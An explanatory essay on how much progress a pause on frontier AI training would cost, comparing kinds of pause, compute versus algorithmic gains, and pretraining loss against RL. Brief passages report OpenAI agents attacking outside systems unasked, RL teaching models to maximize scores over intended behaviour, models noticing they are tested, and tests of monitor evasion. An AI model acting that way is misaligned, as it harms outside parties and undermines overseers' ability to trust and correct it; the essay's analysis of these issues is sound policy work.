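# Would pausing frontier AI training cost much progress? What training runs contribute and what continues without them

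## What a training pause would stop and what would carry on

A training pause is a halt to some or all training of frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. Training uses data and computing power to adjust a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its responses. A government could order a pause, several companies could agree on one, or a single company could stop on its own. Models already in service would keep running, so the public could go on using them as before even if companies stopped building more powerful ones tomorrow. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that many people instead imagine somebody shutting down ChatGPT when they hear "slow down AI". How much a pause would slow progress therefore depends on how much of AI's progress comes from new training, and how much from better methods, better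 software and wider use of existing models.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he called on companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed his call within days, Business Standard reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) Amodei described a full pause as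 infeasible and undesirable. But OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some training by then, so how much progress a delay would lose had become a practical question.

### Making and using a frontier model

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a simplified account of how a company develops a model. The company builds a very large computer, uses it to pretrain the model on a huge, unsorted body of data, and then applies other techniques to draw out what the model can do.

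Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a base model. Researchers evaluate it by its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, on text kept out of the training data. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means an average uncertainty equal to that of a coin toss. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's latest models are below 0.8.

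A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish jobs. Companies train it to do these things in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Post-training includes fine-tuning on chosen examples of good answers and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the RL stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. *Glimpses of AI Progress*, a Pathways AI essay on the reasoning models of early 2025, reports that rewards for verifiably correct answers were enough for r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to learn to catch its errors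 and check its work, and that these habits carried over to tasks without such rewards, such as writing stories. RL can also take a great deal of computing power, so a "large training run" need not be a pretraining run.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the company runs the model for its users, which is called inference. A model can often get a better answer by using more inference compute to reason for longer. This gain depends partly on earlier training. James Tillman observes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that models learn many of the most effective methods for using extra compute, rather than getting them from outside software. Outside software does provide a scaffold, which gives the model tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks. A coding agent's scaffold, for instance, passes the model a request, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output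 and repeats the cycle until the program works. An engineer can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon without changing the model's weights.

### The argument that a pause would cost little

Large training runs are one of several sources of progress. While a company trains its next flagship model, its researchers also look for methods that get the same result with less computing power and assemble better data, its engineers improve scaffolds (the software built around models), and customers find new uses for the last model. Pausing the largest runs would not stop this work. It would also free staff and chips for it, so the pause should cause a smaller loss of progress than the past contribution of large runs would suggest.

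Suppose that capability depends on effective compute, which is a run's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (how much capability each unit of training compute yields). Let c and a be the yearly growth rates of these two factors, measured in logarithms so that they add. Without a pause, effective compute grows at the rate c + a. If a pause holds training compute fixed, effective compute still grows at the rate a, so reaching any given level of capability takes (c + a)/a times as long. That is twice as long if the two factors contribute equally, and one and a half times as long if algorithms contribute twice as much as added compute.

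This reasoning predates the present debate. It came up in an online discussion of research that split progress in image recognition into better algorithms, more computing power and more data, and found the algorithms about as important as the other two. A reviewer of the research pointed out that proposals for a pause almost always target very large runs. Algorithmic research also uses a lot of compute, but spreads it across many small experiments, which such a pause would not affect. The reviewer estimated that even an indefinite ban on runs beyond the current size would at most roughly double the time to reach a given capability, a delay of years rather than decades.

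A critic in the same discussion objected that compute is a cause of algorithmic progress, because researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments. On this view, the rate a would fall once compute stopped growing. This is a serious objection to the claim that research would flourish under a freeze on all computing power. It is weaker against a limit on the size of single runs, which would let small experiments continue, although nobody in the exchange could say how many methods researchers can discover or confirm only at large scale.

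Recent disclosures have made the argument look stronger. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from algorithms, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. This shows that ever larger runs are not the only way to make progress. But Anthropic still had to train each of those models, and the better algorithms reached users through that training. The argument is therefore good against a pause that limits the size of runs, but much weaker against one that stops all training. An estimate of how much progress a pause would lose means little unless it specifies which kind of pause it covers.

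### Five kinds of pause

The mildest rule is *no new larger base models*. Developers may not pretrain anything bigger than today's base models, but they may apply as much RL and fine-tuning as they like to existing ones. This still allows a lot of progress. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raised capability drastically without lowering pretraining loss at all. But he thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly from better pretraining, and that later training mostly draws out what is already there. Ajeya Cotra and Jean-Stanislas Denain of the evaluation organisation METR calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI attributes most of this to long-term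 investments in research and compute. A limit on size would not block all such gains, since better methods and data can produce a better base model of the same size. Pachocki's proposed limits on loss would be stricter in that respect.

A second rule is *no training of any kind above a compute limit*. The limit has to apply to the combined compute of every stage that goes into a model, including pretraining and RL, or a developer could split one large run into several permitted ones. How much training the rule stops depends on where the limit is set. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Any fixed limit also weakens over time. Rodriguez compares it to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a run at the limit next year will achieve as much as a run at three times the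 limit would today.

Under *only small updates to existing models*, developers may not train new frontier models but may keep adjusting existing ones. Charlie Guthmann described this case in a September 2026 forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* In his scenario, the weights of the leading models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, are open to everyone, or an open model has caught up with them. Each team may spend about 1/100 of a model's original training compute per year on changing its weights, a fraction Guthmann offers as a rough guess. Teams may also rewrite scaffolds and the interfaces that other programs use to call the model, run data centres more efficiently, and build new companies and work practices around the model. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 10^24 FLOP a year, so one team would need a century to match the original run's compute.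 A hundred teams would match it in a year, but their compute would be split among a hundred separate versions of the model.

A ban on *any weight changes at all* would freeze every model as it stands. Developers could not train away a fault they discovered after the pause began, and a model could learn of recent events only from documents given to it. Developers could still build scaffolds, let models reason for longer and find new uses for them. Taken literally, the ban would also forbid the small trial runs that algorithmic research depends on. A looser version would freeze only the models in public use and let laboratories keep experimenting.

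The last kind restricts hardware, leaving fewer chips able to train. It doesn't limit the size of any particular run, so a developer could still put all its remaining chips into one large model. But unlike the limits on size, it reduces experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use for trials. The loss may still be smaller than it sounds. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article on the rivalry between American and Chinese laboratories, each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the step before. If a step takes ten times the compute, a developer that loses half its chips falls back by log 2/log 10, or about 0.3 of a step. This calculation covers only a model's final run, not the experiments that the lack of chips would prevent.

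Some measures described as slowing AI down do not pause training. ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute from rules that make laboratories hold back finished models for testing, because capabilities inside the laboratory grow just as fast under the testing rules. Amodei prefers a conditional rule to a limit on compute, according to the Ukrainian news site UA.News in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. He wants the law to bar the training and deployment of models past a certain level of capability unless adequate safeguards are in place. Such a rule could lead to any of the five pauses or none, depending on how quickly developers met the conditions.

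### Three meanings of progress

"Progress" can mean research knowledge about how to build better models, the capability of the best model available to users, or economic and human benefits such as higher output, cures and saved time. The three usually rise together, but during a pause they can advance at different rates. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said during the September debate that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In that case, knowledge would advance without any improvement in the models people can use.

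The gap exists mainly because many discoveries are better training methods or datasets, which raise capability only once somebody trains a model with them. A more efficient way to pretrain does nothing for a model that has already been pretrained, whereas a better scaffold or a cheaper way to run inference helps as soon as an engineer installs it. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 is a small example. The company's smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Any pretraining improvements those projects find can't be used until the January run.

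Suppose a pause of the third kind, with only small updates to existing models, lasts two years, and small experiments still double algorithmic efficiency each year. At the end, researchers know how to get four times as much from a given amount of compute, but the best available model has improved only as far as small updates and better scaffolds allow. The first full training run after the pause can use the whole fourfold gain at once, so models quickly make up part of the progress they missed. People who worry about this rebound call the unused potential an overhang. Measured by research knowledge, the pause would have lost little progress. The loss could look large if we instead compared the models on sale in the second year with those that would otherwise have been on sale.

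The benefits of an existing model can grow for years without further training, as firms reorganise their work and users learn what the model is good for. Rodriguez thinks that present models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Guthmann therefore has reason to ask about GDP growth and capabilities growth separately, over one year, five years and longer. But even if capabilities catch up after a pause, not every delayed benefit is recovered. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If a pause delays a cure like that, faster progress afterwards does not help the people who die in the meantime.

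## How much past progress came from larger training runs

The formula in the first section calculates a delay from the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Both rates are hard to determine, because companies usually keep the compute of their training runs secret and researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform.

### Effective compute and the use of logarithms

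Effective compute is E = C × A, where C is a run's training compute and A is its algorithmic efficiency. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as an earlier baseline counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

Because C and A multiply, so do their yearly growth factors. If C grows fourfold in a year and A sixfold, E grows 24-fold. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, ln E = ln C + ln A, so each factor's share of the growth is its share of the sum. In the example, ln 4 + ln 6 = ln 24, or 1.39 + 1.79 = 3.18. Compute's share is 1.39/3.18, about 44%, and efficiency's is 56%. An unchanged factor has a growth factor of 1 and a share of zero, because ln 1 = 0. Adding the growth factors themselves would give compute a share of 4/(4 + 6), or 40%, but it would also give an unchanged factor a share of 1/7 alongside a sixfold gain.

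Logarithms also fit because capability scores tend to rise by about the same amount each time training compute grows tenfold. A given share of logarithmic growth therefore corresponds to roughly the same share of the gain in capability.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace that made the same comparison between algorithms and hardware in several older fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace found that algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, which would make them between a third and a half of the total. She suggested treating this estimate as optimistic, since people notice fast-moving problems more and find it easier to measure progress on them.

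### A single scale for capability

For language models, the main earlier estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They used results from more than 200 models on long-used text datasets to estimate how much less compute later models needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the resulting gain at 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. Old text datasets allow consistent comparisons over many years, but they mostly test how well a model predicts text, so they miss much of what post-training adds.

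*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, is an attempt to measure broader abilities. It combines 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models, because a single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a narrow range of ability. GPT-2 and a much weaker model would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and two strong reasoning models would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older common-sense test.

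They gave each model a capability Q, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assumed that

score = σ(s(Q − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A fitting program then adjusts all the values of Q, D and s until the predicted scores lie as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can end up on the same scale without ever having taken the same test, provided that other models link their tests together. On this scale the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year.

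Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has adapted the method for an internal index, the AECI. According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, the AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few of its data points connect the internal tests with the public ones, so AECI scores can't be reliably compared with ECI scores.

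The data do not fix the zero point or unit size of either index, so Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. That choice doesn't matter here, because it cancels out of any share. The spacing between models is a bigger worry, because a step from 1 to 2 equals a step from 2 to 3 only if the assumed S-curve is right. A different curve could keep every model in the same order while stretching one end of the scale. The hardest benchmarks also have few good scores to fit, so Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate those difficulties. A single number also can't show where a model specialises. Several Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

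The index's units can be converted into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. In the researchers' fit, one unit multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so half a unit would take a model from ten-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, and another half would take it from one hour to more than six. An employer deciding what work to give the model might well not consider these two steps equal, even though they are equal on the index.

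### Where the sixfold figure comes from

To separate compute from methods, Ho and colleagues assumed that

Q = k ln C + b.

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is everything else that makes one model better than another. The researchers estimated k within families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. Fitting the line to all models at once would give a misleading k, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Three families had enough data (Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units.

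After estimating k, they could subtract the contribution of compute from each frontier model's score and see how b changed over time. It rose by 0.297 units a year. To match one year's gain through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The claim that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year refers to this equivalent increase in compute.

The estimates are very uncertain, ranging across the three families from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The table shows how the central estimates change with k. The second-to-last column shows the gain at fixed compute as a share of the total frontier gain of 0.55 units. The last column shows the slowdown that the first section's formula gives for that share if training compute stops growing.

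| Source of k | k | Gain at fixed compute (units a year) | Efficiency growth a year | Methods' share of frontier gain | Time to reach a given level if compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 55% | 1.8× as long |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 47% | 2.1× as long |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 73% | 1.4× as long |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | 54% | 1.9× as long |
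| All models with known or estimated compute | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× | 38% | 2.6× as long |

The efficiency figures differ by a factor of seven, but the shares differ by less than a factor of two, because the calculation of efficiency growth puts k inside an exponential, which magnifies any error in it. So "about half of the gain came from better methods" is a safer reading of this work than "efficiency grows sixfold a year". The two extreme rows are also the least trustworthy. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result and cannot explain it, and the last row has the bias that led them to use families. Even the middle rows rest on a dozen models from one company. The statistical error within each row is also wide. With LLaMA 2's value of k, the gain at fixed compute could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.47 units a year.

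As a check, the researchers also looked for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median around 10-fold, but they consider this method unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a month of algorithmic progress would imply a 5^12-fold gain in a year, which is more than 200 million-fold.

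### How fast training compute has grown

If methods supplied about 0.30 of the 0.55 units a year, compute supplied the other 0.25. At a k of 0.168, that corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. This inference is rough because the two figures come from slightly different sets of models, and it describes the years up to 2025.

Spending estimates for 2026 are more recent but less direct evidence of compute's contribution. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. If training compute grew as fast as spending, and efficiency grew sixfold a year, compute would account for 44% of the growth in effective compute at Anthropic and 38% at OpenAI. With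 the older efficiency estimate of 2.7-fold a year, Anthropic's figure would be 58%.

Spending growth could overstate or understate the growth in training compute, though. Spending includes chips used to serve customers and run research trials, and their number may be growing faster than the number used in any one training run. But newer chips do more operations per dollar, so compute can grow faster than spending.

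### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's December 2026 statements suggest that its spending has been a poor guide to the size of its training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years.

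If training compute has grown slowly, it must account for a smaller share of progress than the spending figures imply. For example, if a company's largest run grew by only 50% in a year while efficiency still rose sixfold, compute would account for 18% of the growth in effective compute. Freezing the size of runs would then lengthen the time to a given capability by less than a quarter.

Anthropic did not publish the numbers needed for this calculation. It gave a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of one year's models, which doesn't show how fast training compute grew, and the exceptions matter. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN also notes McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training and RL, which rules out Anthropic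 having simply moved its compute from one stage to another. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models leaves room for Mythos and Fable, the company's largest, to have used more. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the run Anthropic has delayed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If those guesses are right, Anthropic's biggest runs are still growing fivefold each generation, even though most of the models it sells are much smaller.

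The smaller models may also depend on the larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually bigger one. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8, from the tier below Fable, was trained partly by distillation from the pretrained version of Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's own FLOP count leaves out a large run that it depended on. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis for this reason, although they could not always identify them. During a pause on large runs, developers could still distill from the big models they already have, but they would get no better ones to imitate.

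The disclosure does show that a fixed compute limit restrains developers less than those who set it may expect. Nesov estimates that methods new in 2026 give about three times as much effective compute. With them, a developer could match Fable 5.0 using 10^26 FLOP, a third of what Nesov thinks the original took. McCandlish likewise warned that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not hold for the rest of the industry. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives conclusions on this subject but had to leave out most of the best evidence at Anthropic's request.

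### From past shares to the cost of a pause

The table's 54% would be the share of progress that survives a limit on training compute only if methods kept improving at their average past rate and models could benefit from those improvements without any growth in compute.

The pace of progress has varied widely around the average. Ho and colleagues found a break in the frontier trend in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. They link the faster pace to reasoning models. If compute contributed a steady 0.25 units a year throughout, which is only an assumption, the share due to methods rose from a little over a quarter to nearly two thirds. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), adds that the 2024 break reflected OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, also by a factor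 of about two. This looks more like two companies adopting the same advance at different times than like a smooth yearly rate. Earlier progress was also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the efficiency gain it measured to a single architectural change, the switch to the transformer. A pause of a year or two might coincide with such an advance or fall between two of them, and a long-run average is little help in predicting which.

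The share due to methods also combines several sources of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot explain by more labour and capital and therefore credit to productivity. Likewise, b includes whatever raises scores without adding to training compute. Some of this comes from better pretraining methods, better data or RL, and some comes from outside training, since the scaffold and how long the model reasons before it answers can affect benchmark results. A pause could stop some of these and leave others untouched, so an estimate that adds them together cannot show how much progress would continue under each of the five kinds of pause.

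It may not be possible to divide past progress between compute and methods, because they grew together and each may have needed the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that multiplying compute by efficiency is the wrong model, and offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. If capability equals the smaller of the two factors, and both start equal and double every year, capability also doubles every year. Freezing either factor would stop progress completely, so each seems responsible for all of the growth and there are no separate shares to calculate.

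The truth probably lies between this case and the simple product. Experiments suggest that some important methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model processes each token. In this example, the method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Measured efficiency would therefore rise as runs grew, even if nobody discovered anything new. Limiting the size of runs would stop that part of the gain but preserve the savings the method already provides at the current size.

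How much this matters depends on the length of time over which efficiency is measured. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure it every few months. Run sizes change little in that time, so the companies' internal figures should be only slightly too high. Ho and colleagues' figure covers several years in which compute grew enormously. They acknowledge that efficiency may improve faster at some scales than at others, but they lacked the data to test this. This effect makes their 0.3 units a year more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of efficiency gains under a limit on run size.

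The choice of units also affects how large the loss looks. On the index, a freeze in training compute reduces yearly progress from 0.55 units to 0.3, so a little over half remains. In terms of time horizons, the same slowdown means that the length of the tasks a model can handle grows about threefold a year instead of 7.6-fold. After two years, the tasks would be 9 times as long as at the start, compared with 58 times without the freeze. Someone who values AI for the length of the jobs it can take over would therefore lose more than four fifths of the capability they expected by then.

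Measuring the effect of a pause as a delay avoids this disagreement, because the date when a model reaches a given level doesn't depend on the units used to measure that level. The table's central estimate is that two years of ordinary progress would take about 3.7 years with training compute frozen, and the other rows range from 2.8 to 5.2 years. These estimates assume that developers keep training new models at the permitted size and that research continues at its previous pace.

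## New base models compared with further training of existing ones

The mildest of the five pauses bans larger base models but allows later training. How much it would slow progress depends on how far developers can improve existing base models through further training, above all with RL. Outsiders long had to guess at this because companies kept their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI published its losses in November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December, so outsiders can now see how much capability rose while the loss stayed the same.

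### What pretraining and RL each change

A small drop in pretraining loss can reflect a large improvement, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy to predict. In a computer program, a closing bracket or the second half of a variable's name is nearly certain. Suppose that a model can predict one token in fifty only by working out what the program does. If a better model raises the probability of the correct token in those cases from 10% to 40%, the average loss falls by (ln 4)/50, or about 0.028. This equals the entire difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025.

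RL trains on whole attempts. In a simple version, the model writes 16 solutions to a math problem and a program checks the answers. If four are right, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes every token in the right solutions more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token in the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Over many thousands of problems, this builds habits like the error-checking that r1 learned. RL doesn't change the loss that companies report for a model, because researchers measure it on the base model before RL begins.

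If all 16 solutions are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore needs a base model that succeeds at least occasionally. In 64 attempts, a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 6% chance of succeeding at least once, while a better base model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 96% chance. Developers can reduce this problem by starting with easier tasks, but the difference is still a good reason to expect RL to achieve more on a stronger base.

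### Large gains at the same loss

Kaplan compared the published losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. The table shows his figures as reported by IT之家 and Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The last column converts each gain into months at about 13.6 AECI points a year, the trend Anthropic fitted to its own best models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

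| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score | Gain over the first model in the group, in months of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 | – |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | – |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 14 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 19 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 9 |

In the eleven months between the releases of GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), OpenAI's models gained 22 points, or 19 months' worth of progress, while the loss changed by 0.002. The three Claude models gained nine months' worth in the eight months between their releases, so Anthropic stayed on its trend without a better base model.

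The conversion into months makes the gain look smaller, because the trend mostly covers a period when reasoning models were already improving fast. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier moved about half as quickly before April 2024, and at that pace 22 points would have taken more than three years. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists o3 at 146.8 on the public index, and Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4o at 128.8, a gap of 18 points rather than 22. RL also doesn't account for all of the gain, because o3 reasons for longer before it answers.

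OpenAI's longer record supports the same conclusion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. During that period, OpenAI's score on the public index rose from 126 with the first GPT-4 to 150 with GPT-5. GPT-5 was then at or near the frontier, even though OpenAI's base models had stopped improving as measured by loss.

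But OpenAI made new base models after the GPT-4 of 2023, rather than only training that one further. One of them, GPT-4o, was far cheaper to run. RL requires a model to produce a huge number of long attempts, so a cheaper model allows much more RL on the same budget. A rule against new base models would have prevented this, unless it applied only to larger ones. Part of the flat stretch may also come from how OpenAI measured it. GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, from GPT-4. If each new token covers 5% more text, the same loss per token means about 5% less loss per character. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured its curve explains the curve's shape, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out.

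The public index clearly shows the speed-up that Ho and colleagues dated to April 2024 and linked to reasoning models. The industry's best score rose by about 4 points in the fifteen months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), by 20 in the next fourteen months, up to GPT-5, and by another 12 in the ten months after that, up to Claude Fable 5. The April 2024 date only loosely matches the arrival of reasoning models, though, since the first one, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the supposed break.

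In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that such gains had come largely without larger training runs. Their examples include FrontierMath, where the best score rose from about 10% to 25% within the year, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where it rose from 5% to 25%. They took this as a sign that developers still had clever techniques to find. But all of these models had gone through new training, so a pause that stopped RL would have stopped these gains too.

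### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

In OpenAI's essay, Pachocki proposes a speed limit for AI developers. They would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He includes loss among the measurements even though he knows that reasoning raises capability without lowering the loss. Each limit would have a concrete milestone for lifting it, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

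Better methods let developers reach the same loss, such as 0.70, with less compute, so they weaken a limit on compute but not a limit on loss. This matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could lead to a rapid series of pretraining discoveries as early as 2027. He has seen something similar in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and important results began to arrive one after another when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities to appear somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which abilities.

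How much progress such a limit would prevent depends on the loss at which it is set. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.9 with GPT-5.2, in December 2025, to about 0.76 in less than a year. At that pace, the company would reach a limit of 0.70 in roughly another five months. After that, the amount of progress prevented could rise quickly. Some of the uncertainty in any text is irreducible, so loss has a floor, though its level is unknown. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

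Applying one limit to every company would take some technical work, since companies test on different data and split text into tokens differently. Microsoft has already made one comparison using OpenAI's tokenizer and test set. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests using bits per byte for comparisons with other companies. This is the loss per token divided by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes in a token.

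Kaplan's main objection is that the loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. Going by the table, a limit set anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. He also expects developers to game any such limit. For example, a company could leave some useful data out of pretraining, measure the loss, and add the data in a later stage.

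A limit on pretraining alone would also change what developers work on. Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that they would turn to smaller base models with heavier, possibly less safe post-training. A badly designed RL task can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what was intended. Results from Anthropic's recent models are partly consistent with this concern. The company's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2, but Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Kaplan's points, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods, which would add to the overhang.

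Kaplan would rather combine several measures: capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the companies and a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. A ceiling on capability scores would prevent more progress than a ceiling on loss set at the same model's level, because it would also block the gains from RL.

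### What a stronger base model adds

Kaplan's figures leave out one important case, a model with both GPT-4.5's base and o3's RL. GPT-4o had an older base and little RL, o3 had a similar base and a lot of RL, and GPT-4.5 had a better base without comparable RL. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which is the fair comparison. If the gains from the better base and from RL add up, GPT-4.5's base with o3's RL would have scored 137 + 22 = 159, nine months of trend ahead of o3. The combined gain could be smaller if a good base and good RL fix the same mistakes, or larger if a better base gives RL more correct attempts to learn from.

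GPT-5.5, a later model, comes close to filling the gap. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, it has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and it benefited from another year of work on RL. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 on the public index, 15 points above o3. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the better base, how much from RL, and how much from the Pro version using more compute on each answer, but the result doesn't support the idea that OpenAI wasted money on the better base.

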